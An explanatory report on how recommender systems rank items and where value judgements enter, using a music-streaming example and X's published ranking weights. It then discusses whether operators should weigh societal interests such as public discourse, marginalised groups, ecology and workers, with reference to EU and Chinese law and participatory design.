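# Societal Interests in Recommender Design: Public Discourse, Marginalised Communities, Ecology and Workers

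## How a recommender ranks items and where value judgements enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a typed query. Recommenders fill social media feeds, build playlists, suggest products in online shops and show job openings to applicants. A search engine needs a query, but as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, nobody can search for a news event they have not yet heard of. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan identifies Amazon's, from the late 1990s, as the first widely known large recommender. Netflix followed in 2000 and social media companies in the 2010s. By then, social media users had far more to read than they had time for. Just before Instagram began to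 rank its feed in 2016, its users were missing 70% of the posts in it.

The operator of a recommender is the company or public body that runs it and sets its goals. Much of the operator's work is ordinary engineering, such as making the software fast. But some design decisions are normative choices, meaning that they depend on a judgement about what the system ought to do. *NORMalize 2024*, the outline of an academic workshop on the subject (Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2024), gives news as an example. A publisher that wants to inform readers will favour timely coverage of important events. If it wants to educate them, it will show them more views unlike their own, and if it wants to entertain them, it will follow their tastes. These aims are all legitimate, but they can exclude one another, and the publisher cannot choose between them on engineering grounds.

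A hypothetical music-streaming service can illustrate where value judgements enter. A listener opens the app and sees ten recommended tracks from a catalogue of tens of millions.

### Gathering candidates

The service cannot run its best model on every track while the listener waits, so a faster first step, called candidate generation, cuts the catalogue to a few hundred tracks. These include tracks from artists the listener follows, tracks that people with similar histories have played, and new releases. A track left out at this step will not appear in the list, however well it would have scored later.

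The first normative choice is which items are eligible to be candidates at all. In 2025 the streaming company Deezer began detecting AI-generated tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. It has since excluded more than 42 million, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports Deezer's figure that half of all new uploads in July 2026 were fully AI-generated. Some listeners might have enjoyed some of the excluded tracks, but Deezer judged that human musicians should have the space in its recommendations. For search, it instead plans a switch that lets each listener exclude AI-generated music or leave it in.

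### Predicting actions and adding them up

For each remaining candidate, a model uses records of how similar people responded to similar tracks to estimate how likely this listener is to take certain actions, such as playing the track to the end, saving it or skipping it. These are guesses about rare events. Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most social platforms, and only a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are still useful because they are fairly accurate in aggregate.

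The service then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which it orders the tracks. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the listener, i is the track, and n is the number of actions the model predicts. The term p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that this listener takes the first action on this track, and w₁ is the weight, which sets how much that prediction counts. Unwelcome actions get negative weights. Some systems also include predicted amounts, such as seconds of listening, in the same sum.

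Suppose the service predicts three actions for two tracks:

| Track | Plays to the end (weight 1) | Saves (weight 5) | Skips early (weight −2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit by a famous singer | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Song by a little-known band | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

With a weight of 5 on saves, the hit ranks first. If the company raises that weight to 10, the hit scores 0.30 and the band's song scores 0.55, so the band's song ranks first. The order changes, with the same listener, tracks and model, because somebody at the company decided that a save is better evidence of a good recommendation than they had previously thought.

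The choice of which actions to predict comes before the choice of weights and gets less attention. Narayanan distinguishes explicit actions, such as liking a post, from implicit ones, such as pausing over it. When Twitter published part of its code in 2023, he welcomed the fact that it appeared to contain no predictions of implicit actions. He argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that ranking by such predictions would amplify trashy material that people cannot help staring at. The company, now called X, has since added viewing time to its ranking formula.

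X released the working weights of its main feed on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The fullest reading of the release, the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, describes about sixty predictions for each post in the feed. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

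X's weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the counts of likes and reports the post has already received. Some readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 1 in 50 chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.002. According to comments in X's code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A weight therefore mixes a judgement about importance with a correction for rarity, and an outsider who sees only the weights cannot separate the two.

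Platforms also change these weights over time. Mick, who reads each of X's releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, in a formula meant to bring friends and family back into the feed. The next year its staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 they cut the reshare weight to 1.5, but comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this continued to reward divisive posts, since those draw comments, but he has no internal documents to confirm it.

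Better machine learning does not make this judgement unnecessary. X describes its current system as free of "every single hand-engineered feature", but the same description defines the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and people at X set those weights. Narayanan reports a similar attitude among engineers, who ask what right they have to decide what people should see when the data can reveal what people want. They have a point, since an engineer who guessed that users want posts about work during office hours might well guess wrong. But the data record only what users did, on the actions the operator chose to count, and people act on things they dislike. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's feed put engagement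 first and served people more of what they hate.

### Re-ordering, and what a rank is worth

Recommenders rarely rank items by score alone. A listener who has played one singer all week could get ten songs by that singer, so the service adjusts the ranking with rules. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Most posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. To help newcomers get seen, one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place. Each rule shifts attention from some authors to others, and setting each number involves a value judgement.

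How much attention is at stake depends on how quickly it falls from one rank to the next. This assumed fall is the position discount, and researchers commonly use the formula

discount(rank) = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

which gives 1 for the first place, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. With it one can calculate exposure, the attention an item or group of items receives because of its ranks. If the band's song drops from first place to third, the formula halves its exposure.

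*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) partially checks the formula. In the study, 585 American Reddit users saw screenshots of the site's popular feed, ten posts at a time, and picked one to three posts they would like to read more about. Different participants saw the same ten posts rotated into different positions, so differences between the posts could not explain the result. The top position drew 13.27% of all selections and the tenth drew 9.00%. The odds that a participant would select a post were about 40% lower in the lower half of the list than at the top. Only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices.

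Rank matters, though people barely notice that it does. But attention falls much more gently down the list than the standard formula implies. For a list of ten, the formula would give the first item 22% of the attention and the tenth about 6%. The experiment may understate the fall in real use, because participants had two minutes to look at a static image, while people scrolling through an app may never reach the tenth item. Anyone who measures exposure with the formula should check its assumption about attention against the service in question.

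### Logging, retraining and testing

The service shows the list, logs what the listener does, and retrains the model on that log. This creates a feedback loop. The log contains responses only to tracks the service displayed, and the top track gets plays partly because of its position. Engineers try to correct for this. They also reserve some places for exploration, meaning tracks whose appeal is still uncertain, because the model can't learn that people like a band that never appears. The number of places to reserve is a value judgement, since more exploration helps artists without an audience but may make the list worse for the current listener.

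Before changing a weight or a rule, operators usually run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version, everyone else keeps the old one, and the operator compares the two. Someone has to choose which metric counts as success. Facebook once trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world" and ranked them lower. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. A company that defined success as less objectionable content would have judged the first version successful.

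Tests also miss some effects. Facebook found that more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, and most tests do not run that long. No such test, however long, can isolate a harm to society as a whole, because the harm also affects the comparison group. If a ranking damages an election, for example, it harms people in both groups and people who have never installed the app.

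### Why engagement became the usual goal

Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Operators use it as a proxy for things they care about more, such as income or returning users, because it is quick to measure and the data are plentiful. A music service can tell within minutes whether a listener skipped a track, but it cannot tell how playing that track affects next year's revenue. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because completed views were orders of magnitude more numerous. Plentiful data also let operators run tests quickly. Where a service earns its revenue from advertising, engaged users see more advertisements.

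Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the decisions of feed designers. A subscription service, for example, earns the same fee whether a customer listens for one hour or fifty, so it depends on retention rather than listening time. Stray and colleagues say current designs struggle to optimise for retention. Spotify accordingly describes its aim in *Make It Personal* as "optimising for long-term satisfaction rather than for short-term clicks". This aim is difficult to act on in music. Spotify research published by EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry, notes that much listening happens with the phone out of sight. A track that plays to the end may therefore have delighted the listener or gone unheard.

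Online shops can come closer to ranking items by what they want, because they know the profit on each purchase. Other operators, such as news publishers, may run a recommender without aiming to make money. A public-service broadcaster with a music app might count it a success if listeners discover local artists, even if they spend less time listening. The broadcaster still needs a measure of success, and since it can't use income, it has to argue openly about what its service is for.

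### Who else has a stake

Everything in the log so far concerns the listener. A stakeholder is anyone affected by a recommender, whether or not they use it. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) sort stakeholders into six types in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, and most of the table follows their music streaming example.

| Type | Meaning | In music streaming | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
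| Consumers | People who receive the recommendations | Listeners | Ratings, sharing, musical knowledge |
| Providers | Those who create or stand behind the items | Record labels | Revenue, exposure |
| Upstream | Those affected through the providers | Songwriters, artists | Royalties, playlist inclusion |
| Downstream | Those affected by what consumers choose | Concert venues | Ticket and merchandise sales |
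| System | The organisation that runs the recommender | The streaming company | Revenue, customer retention |
| Third parties | Those with no direct contact who still have an interest | Regulators | Compliance with the law |

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. An artist who uploads her own recordings is a provider, but she is an upstream stakeholder if a label supplies them for her. Third parties matter most for what follows, because they include people whom an operator has no commercial reason to consider. A societal interest is something that matters to people beyond the user and the operator and that a ranking can help or harm.

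These stakeholders have competing interests in the same ten places. The company may earn more by favouring the famous singer, which deprives the little-known band of the audience it is trying to build. Burke and colleagues say that operators routinely take such considerations into account but are reluctant to discuss them. Spotify is a rare exception, acknowledging at the bottom of a help page that the cost of content may influence what it recommends. The datasets usually available to outside researchers contain almost nothing about anyone but consumers. The weighted sum also leaves out the interests of the band, the songwriter and the venue, who do not click on anything in the listener's app, unless the operator finds a way to measure those interests and adds them to the score.

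## Deciding which interests count and who decides

The band, the songwriter and the concert venue cannot add themselves to the ranking score. Someone at the operator would have to do it, and it is fair to ask why anyone there should. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. A ranking needs a criterion.
2. Every criterion favours some people over others.
3. Whoever picks the criterion answers for its foreseeable effects.
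4. So operators answer for the foreseeable effects of their rankings, including effects on people who never use the service.

A recommender clearly needs a criterion for choosing what to show. Stray and colleagues point out that ruling out bad items is not enough, because a news recommender that drops every false story still has to choose among the true ones. Orders that look neutral are criteria too. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, and so does a random order, since each extra post is another chance to be picked.

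Every criterion favours someone because places in a list are scarce. If a list has ten places, an item that moves up pushes another one down. The ranking can also benefit or harm people and places outside the platform. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi give the examples of a wildlife reserve that suffers because a recommender keeps suggesting a popular route, and a population that loses herd immunity because false claims about vaccines spread on a social platform.

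The argument depends mainly on the premise about foreseeable effects, which rests on the ordinary moral rule that people are responsible for harm they could foresee, even if they did not intend it. Operators can foresee many effects because they log what users do and test most changes. Once they have noticed a harm, as Facebook's staff did with viral posts, they can expect more of it. Being responsible for an effect means owing the people affected a justification or, if there is none, a change. It does not require an operator to maximise everyone's welfare.

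In an earlier article, *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, the same three philosophers classify the ways a recommender can wrong people. It can make them worse off or violate their rights, either immediately or by exposing them to the risk. An operator can in principle weigh one person's loss against another's gain, but rights usually limit what it may do to achieve any gain. Exposing people to risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, just as a doctor who treats a patient negligently has wronged that patient even if the patient recovers. An operator may therefore be accountable to people before anyone has proved damage.

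The argument leaves many questions open, especially how much each effect should count. An operator could accept every premise, briefly consider the wildlife reserve and change nothing, but it could no longer claim that the reserve was not its concern. The objections below are all attempts to defend that claim.

### "Users choose for themselves"

Fabbri (2023), in *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, raises the worry that a recommender favouring socially preferable items could put the designer's ethics above the user's interest and show people things unrelated to their preferences. Someone shopping for shoes has not asked for moral guidance. This objection succeeds where a choice affects only the user, so someone who wants only sad songs should get them.

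Societal interests are different because other people bear the effects. Milano and colleagues imagine shoppers who each prefer the cheaper product and care little about its packaging or how far it travels. The same people may well want less pollution. A recommender that predicts every purchase correctly can then produce an overall outcome that most of its users would vote against. This is a public goods problem, which better prediction does not solve.

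The objection also assumes that users control what they see. Settings and filters give them some control, but Milano and colleagues argue that these tools shift responsibility onto people who may be unable to manage them, and protect experienced users better than beginners. Choosing a filter can also reveal private information, such as which topics a person finds distressing. Stray and colleagues report that controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice when real controls have large effects. Letting each user set the weights would not help the reserve either, because it is not a user and cannot set any.

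Fabbri proposes that the system ask people about the content before recommending anything, so that they notice what their preferences imply. The range of content stays the same. This respects the user, but it helps the reserve only if users care about it. A nudge goes further. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) defines it as a change in how a service presents options that steers people without removing any option or changing the economic incentives. The usual view that nudges leave freedom of choice intact is less plausible for a ranking that puts a song in 40,000th place than for a pre-ticked box, especially as people seldom realise that position influences them. Engagement rankings steer people in the same way, so this objection applies equally to them.

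### "Managers work for the owners"

Managers run a company with other people's money. If counting the reserve reduces engagement, and engagement brings in revenue, managers who count it are being generous at someone else's expense. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, call the tension between profit and social good one of the most immediate conflicts in this kind of work. Fabbri also accepts that firms may lack the incentive to change their recommenders.

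But a duty to owners governs how managers use the owners' resources, and it cannot give managers a permission the owners never had. A sole owner who ran the same ranking in person would be responsible for its foreseeable harm to others, and hiring a manager does not remove that responsibility.

The duty also doesn't oblige managers to maximise engagement with every list. Milano and colleagues note that online shops often favour less popular products over ones the shopper would probably like better, because they want to sell more of a large catalogue. Nobody accuses their managers of betraying the owners for this. Pursuing other goals may also sacrifice little engagement. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) proposes a lightweight method that pulls all of a news publisher's recommendations towards a goal the publisher has chosen, and aims to preserve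 engagement and personalisation. Some operators, such as public broadcasters and charities, have no owners to whom managers could owe this duty.

The objection does hold as a prediction. A company that bears a cost its rivals avoid will be tempted to stop, however good the argument for continuing. That is a reason to bind all competing companies by law, but it does not show that nobody is responsible for the harm.

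### "Nobody elected the operator"

If a platform decides that society should be more tolerant and ranks posts accordingly, even people who share that aim may dislike the precedent. Digital Humanism, a movement that began in 2019 and wants technology to serve human rights and democracy, objects to this on principle. In *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) write that the state and society make the law, not companies and markets. Ekstrand and colleagues fear that organisations will impose their own vision of social good on people who do not share their values.

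There is also the practical difficulty that users and sellers often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for it, or because the platform is steering people for strategic reasons (Franck and Peitz, 2026, *Recommendation Power*). The paper's list of platform objectives separates "ideological and social influence" from "welfare and public interest", but the two can look identical from outside.

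The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral, so operators steer society whatever they do. This is true, but the lack of a mandate to maximise engagement does not give operators a mandate to maximise tolerance.

A better reply separates two things an operator might do. One is to limit the harm that its own ranking causes, which requires no special authority, just as a factory needs no public mandate to filter its own smoke. The other is to use the ranking to bring about a better society, and here the mandate objection carries real weight. The line between the two can blur. An operator that lowers the weight on comments because that weight was rewarding hostile posts is limiting harm. If it goes on to favour posts that might change people's minds about immigration, it is trying to improve society. The mandate objection therefore limits which interests an operator may add on its own authority,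 and it also bears on how the operator should choose them.

### A test for admitting an interest

The argument and what is left of the objections suggest four conditions. An operator should give an interest a place in its decisions if:

- **The ranking affects it.** An operator answers for what its ranking does, and a general wish to improve the world is not enough.
- **Those affected cannot protect it by leaving.** A listener who gets dull suggestions can switch to another service, and the fear of losing listeners gives the operator a reason to improve. Someone who never joined cannot leave.
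- **The operator can act on it.** There must be something in the candidates, the weights or the re-ordering rules that would make a difference.
- **No one else is better placed.** Milano and colleagues mention traditional retailers, who lose business as Amazon grows. They cannot leave, and Amazon could presumably do something for them. But governments have taxes, planning rules and competition law, along with the authority to use them. Amazon has no good reason to put the fortunes of the high street into its ranking score.

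An interest that passes has earned a hearing. How much weight it then gets is a separate decision.

| Interest | What the ranking does | Why leaving fails | What the operator can change | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public discourse | Selects the news and arguments people see | Election results bind non-users too | Weights on hostile or reliable posts | Governments, at some risk to free speech |
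| Marginalised communities | Shares out exposure and opportunities | People cannot object to a job advert they never saw | Exposure across groups | Courts, usually after the harm |
| Ecology | Promotes some purchases and trips over others | Pollution reaches everyone | Order of products and routes, computing used | Governments, through prices and standards |
| Workers | Decides who gets the next job or the next listener | Leaving costs them their income | Rules for allocating work and exposure | Legislators and unions, on pay and hours |

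All four interests pass, though each has a weak point. For public discourse, the weak point is the evidence of an effect, since Stray and colleagues describe the research on whether recommenders cause polarisation as mixed. For marginalised communities, it is identifying who belongs to which group, because an operator may not have this data and people may not want the operator to have it.

The case for adding ecology to a ranking is weakest on the question of who is better placed to protect it. A government can price carbon across the whole economy, which no shop's ranking can match, and the case is weaker where governments do this well. Without a good carbon price, the operator still knows things a finance ministry doesn't, such as whether a customer would be equally happy with either of two nearly identical kettles.

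Workers should be considered in separate groups, because recommender design affects some more directly than others. A delivery platform's dispatch system assigns orders to couriers, and nobody outside the company can adjust it. The pay of content moderators and data labellers, however, depends far more on their contracts than on the order of a feed. The company has duties to them as a buyer of their labour, and adding another term to the ranking score would do little to fulfil them.

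Prem and colleagues describe a recommender that might suggest ending elderly people's care based on their predicted life expectancy, and they say such systems are feasible. The ranking profoundly affects the patient, who cannot leave, and the operator could easily add a term for the patient's interest. But legislators, courts and doctors are plainly better placed to decide when care may end. Applied mechanically, the test therefore excludes the patient's interest and leaves the operator free to ignore it, which is absurd.

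The last condition determines who should decide and should not be treated as a measure of importance. If the decision belongs to someone else, the operator has to leave it to them, which in this case means offering no such recommendation unless the law allows it. Weighting would be wrong in any case, because a right to care should not be traded against savings. The test works only for rankings that are permitted.

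Some Digital Humanists would go further and say that algorithms should never make such recommendations. Prem and colleagues add that any recommendation affecting other people's livelihood is incompatible with human dignity. Taken literally, their claim would rule out job boards and charities that match borrowers with lenders. The narrower claim about ending care is much easier to defend.

### What existing lists include

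An operator can start from an existing list of values. The longest in this report is the set of 31 that Stray and colleagues published in 2022. They merged four earlier compilations, including a survey of AI ethics policies and a large user study by the BBC, and added ideas from virtue ethics, the ethics of care and African philosophy. About 40 people then each picked a type of recommender and rated how much every value mattered for it. These people came from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies, universities and charities, and they discussed the values in a workshop before the final edit.

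This process covers public discourse well, with separate entries for civic engagement, constructive discourse, diversity, accuracy and informativeness. The entries for fairness and inclusiveness are relevant to marginalised communities. Environmental sustainability has one entry, whose definition draws partly on an engineering standard and so includes "reliability" and "redundancy". But the entry offers a usable measure, the carbon footprint of each product, and suggests steering people towards climate-friendly options and reporting the energy that models use.

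Labour also has one entry. The proposed measure is a questionnaire about whether people find their work meaningful, and the proposed design change is to show users jobs they would want. The entry covers workers only as users looking for a job, and leaves out couriers, moderators and songwriters.

Stray and colleagues say that values concerning ecology and labour "did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms" in their survey or reading, but that this is no reason to dismiss them. The paper's scope probably explains much of the thin coverage. It concentrates on social media, news and entertainment, and largely leaves aside shopping and recruitment. People who rate values for a news feed have little occasion to think about parcels or delivery shifts. The list is a good record of what a well-informed group had on its mind around 2021, but it gives little reason to think that ecology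 and labour matter less.

Digital Humanism offers principles rather than a list like Stray's. These include dignity, self-determination, democracy, and attention to the needs of weaker members of society. It covers power more fully than Stray's list, including who gets to model whom, but hardly covers working conditions. On the environment, Prem and colleagues imagine a flight recommender that grows into a mobility recommender and suggests attending a conference by video, though they admit that this is well beyond current technology and markets. They also concede that such principles give little guidance on implementation, which is a serious weakness in something meant to guide engineers.

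Franck and Peitz describe sixteen categories of aims that platforms may pursue when they design recommendations, whether or not they should. The benchmark is independent advice, and the other fifteen are possible reasons to depart from it. Six concern immediate gain, such as from promoting the platform's own offers or sponsored items, and five concern future gain, such as from engagement and retention. The remaining four are persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological influence, public interest, and the platform's own integrity and safety.

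So the public interest is one of sixteen categories, and it counts as a departure from independent advice just as advertising does. This is a useful discipline, though some readers will find it insulting. An operator that says it moved a product down for the sake of the climate has departed from what an impartial adviser would have recommended. It should expect the same questions as an operator that moved the product down to sell its own.

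### What the law already requires

An operator that follows the law can at least partly answer the charge that nobody elected it. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The act does not define "systemic risk", as the research centre CMPF notes, but people generally take it to mean a risk to society at large.

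Article 34 lists four groups of risks. The first is the spread of illegal content. The second is negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection. In the rest of the list, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, the third group covers civic discourse, elections and public security, and the fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being. When platforms assess these risks, they must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences them.

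The text therefore includes public discourse and non-discrimination, but not the environment or working conditions. The words "in particular" still allow for rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights beyond the seven articles on the list. Article 31 of the Charter gives every worker a right to fair and just working conditions, so a risk to workers could count. The case for the environment is harder to make, because Article 37 only requires the EU to build environmental protection into its policies, and a platform's lawyers would say that this gives nobody a right. But the Charter's article on consumers takes much the same form, and the DSA lists consumer protection as a fundamental right anyway.

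Article 35 requires platforms to act on the assessment. According to the summary in PPC Land's *systemic risk*, their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and platforms must consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since removing too much content is also a risk. One option is to test and adapt the recommender.

This gives a large platform a loose mandate. If it changes its ranking to protect an election, it is carrying out a legal duty. But *Making systemic risk assessments work* describes the act's definitions of risks and measures as vague, and the whole exercise as unknown territory for companies, academics and regulators. According to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), the European Board declined in its first report on these risks to judge whether platforms comply. In practice the platform itself decides what counts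 as a negative effect on civic discourse, so the mandate objection applies to that decision too.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, apply to systems that dispatch work as well as to those that rank content. They therefore cover delivery platforms such as Meituan, which, as China Justice Observer explains, use algorithms to schedule people's tasks and hours. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) provide a full English translation of the rules in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

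Article 20, as abridged in China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, requires platforms to establish and improve their algorithms for allocating these workers' orders, pay, working hours, and rewards and penalties, and to protect their rights to pay, rest and holidays. Article 19 requires services for older people to consider their needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and to watch for fraud. Article 34 of the DSA contains nothing as specific for either group.

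The rules also have gaps. The draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped this ban. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into "excessive consumption", but the phrase appears next to addiction, so the concern is evidently for the user and not the climate. A platform that manipulates its lists of trending topics can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the rules. For breaches of the articles on workers and older people, the rules set no fine of their own and refer officials to other laws.

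The rules on public opinion are substantial. Operators must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and display content that reflects them on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. They may not use their algorithms to influence online public opinion or to evade supervision. These provisions therefore require operators to steer the public, but only on the state's behalf.

Chinese operators thus have the clearest legal mandate, but that would reassure few of the people who raised the mandate objection. Milano and colleagues make the same point about "ethical filters", which would be controversial if a government used them to keep citizens from seeing politically sensitive material. A law helps to answer the objection only where the people subject to it can criticise it and vote to change it.

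### Sharing the decision

Even a good law leaves operators with choices to make. Starke and colleagues describe a four-step approach to these choices, which they call normative thinking: identify the values that matter for the system, work out how each would show up in the recommended content, examine where the values conflict, and justify which should take priority.

In their example of a food recommender, the team might identify health, taste and affordability as its values, and could measure them by a nutrition score, predicted liking and price. These values soon conflict, because not everyone can afford food that is both healthy and to their taste. Locally grown blueberries, for example, are expensive. The team might decide to promote the healthiest options within a customer's usual price range, and explain in writing that recommending food people cannot afford does nothing for their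 health. A service for hospital kitchens could reasonably decide otherwise. Starke and colleagues accept this, and say that the method yields a justified claim about one system in its own setting, not a general design standard.

The written justification is the valuable part because outsiders can dispute it. But five engineers could complete all four steps in an afternoon without consulting anyone else. Their decision would be better reasoned, but the process would not give them any more authority to make it.

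Ekstrand and colleagues want to change who takes part in designing recommender systems. In the usual process, designers have an idea, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run an A/B test. Users contribute mainly through their clicks. The alternative comes from Scandinavian trade union projects that gave workers a say in the technology at their workplaces, and it allows for several levels of influence. Consultation means that designers informally ask people for their opinions. Involvement lets people contribute more substantially to decisions. Participation lets them guide the design process, and they may set its agenda. Co-production gives them an equal say over the goals and the results, including whether to launch the system.

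At the higher levels, people outside the company would help decide which items are eligible, which data the system uses, who can opt out, and what counts as success. They might also conclude that no recommender is needed. Some of this has happened on a small scale. In one project that Ekstrand and colleagues describe, researchers showed their mathematical definitions of fairness to people who post content on social media and profiles on dating sites, and encouraged them to formalise their own definitions.

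Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that most of this approach has not been put into practice. Evaluation metrics are hard to interpret even for specialists. Participants also cannot judge unfairness between groups of creators from their own recommendations, because it is not visible in any single list. Nobody knows how to assemble a manageable group that represents the world's users, sellers and bystanders, so they expect the approach to start with small systems. Starting there is sensible, but it leaves out the platforms whose lack of a mandate worries people most.

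The most detailed recent case comes from Kiva, an American non-profit through which 2.1 million people have lent small sums, usually $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Its recommender selects which loans a lender sees. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. The employees chose search results for a new lender and loans for a personalised email, picked the three factors that mattered most for fairness, and said how they would weigh them.

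The discussions covered more than how many loans each group of borrowers receives. One employee guessed that lenders shown three photographs would choose the borrower with the large, clear smile, and thought this unfair. Another proposed rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Kiva's own staff also raised the mandate objection. One asked how far Kiva wanted to "play God" by telling lenders which loans deserved support, when it could give them good filters and let them choose.

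Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues turned these concerns into indicators that Kiva could track. The indicators include funding rates by region and type of borrower, the characteristics of borrowers' photographs, and the share of lenders who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations. The plan is to put such indicators on a dashboard so that departments with different loyalties can argue over the same figures. Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators, but no group could combine them into an overall verdict, and nobody could predict how improving one would affect the rest. One participant suggested choosing some starting weights and adjusting them by trial and error.

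This is an impressive way to organise disagreement inside an operator, but it falls short as an answer to the mandate objection because no borrower or lender took part. The researchers chose employees because employees will make the decisions. They openly acknowledge that privacy rules kept lenders' details from them and that reaching borrowers across the world raises problems of language, logistics and ethics. Still, the choice of participants may have affected the results. One of the most popular indicators was lender conversion, roughly the share of lenders who come back. The employees reasoned that more returning lenders means more money for borrowers. Perhaps it does, but a commercial platform could defend engagement in the same way.

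Involving outsiders creates its own difficulties. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that feedback can deepen existing inequalities if it comes mostly from the loudest people or those with the most free time. Companies can also hold a single workshop on a finished design and advertise it as participation, which critics call "participation-washing". A simple check is to ask what the participants were able to stop. Even a sincere process may end in deadlock or in a proposal that harms someone who was not invited. The operator can also ignore the result unless it has committed in advance to follow it.

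Some interests have no one who can represent them directly. People who have never heard of the platform will not answer its invitation, and neither future generations nor the wildlife reserve can. An operator can invite a conservation scientist to speak for the reserve, but it then chooses the reserve's representative as well as the ranking. For interests like these, a good measurement of the harm is often the closest substitute for representation.

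## Public sphere health: what it means and how to measure it

The public sphere is the part of social life in which people come across one another's ideas, argue about them and form opinions on public matters. It includes parliaments, newspapers and conversations in pubs. Recommenders now belong to it too, because they select so much of the news and argument that people see.

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) gives the media two jobs: to inform citizens well enough to vote and hold politicians to account, and to provide a forum where a society's different opinions meet. A recommender can do one job at the expense of the other. If it sends a nurse detailed reports on hospital funding and a farmer detailed reports on milk prices, both may be better informed, but they may no longer have any stories in common to debate.

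Political theorists disagree about what a working democracy does, so a feed that one considers healthy can seem unhealthy to another. The word "health" makes the question sound more settled than it is, because doctors broadly agree on what a working heart does.

### Four theories of democracy, four feeds

On the liberal theory, a citizen's main political task is to vote, and people may spend the time between elections as they please. A liberal feed therefore follows its users' interests. Helberger accepts that this may mean cat videos and celebrity news, provided people have freely chosen them. The feed, or some other part of the site, should still warn everyone of a crisis and cover the main issues before an election. Popular opinions may get more space than unpopular ones, but the operator should not deliberately exclude any. Liberals worry most about manipulation, advertisers or parties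 influencing the selection, and one company gaining too much power over opinion.

Participatory theorists expect more of citizens and want them to take an active part in public life. Under this model everyone sees the same main topics, but the articles can differ because some readers may need a simpler text. The feed represents opinions roughly in proportion to their support in society. It may nudge someone who reads only sport towards some politics, and may use a rousing tone to do so.

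Deliberative theorists think people work out what they want by arguing with others. A deliberative feed gives opposing views equal space, regardless of their popularity, and promotes calm and impartial writing. An operator that knows which arguments a reader has already seen can still personalise the feed by recommending ones they haven't.

Critical theorists reply that calm, reasonable debate suits those already in power. Helberger mentions their view only briefly, but *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a full fourth model. A critical feed gives prominence to marginalised people and has room for anger and provocation. However, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) rules out hate speech and conspiracy theories, on the grounds that political opponents are not enemies.

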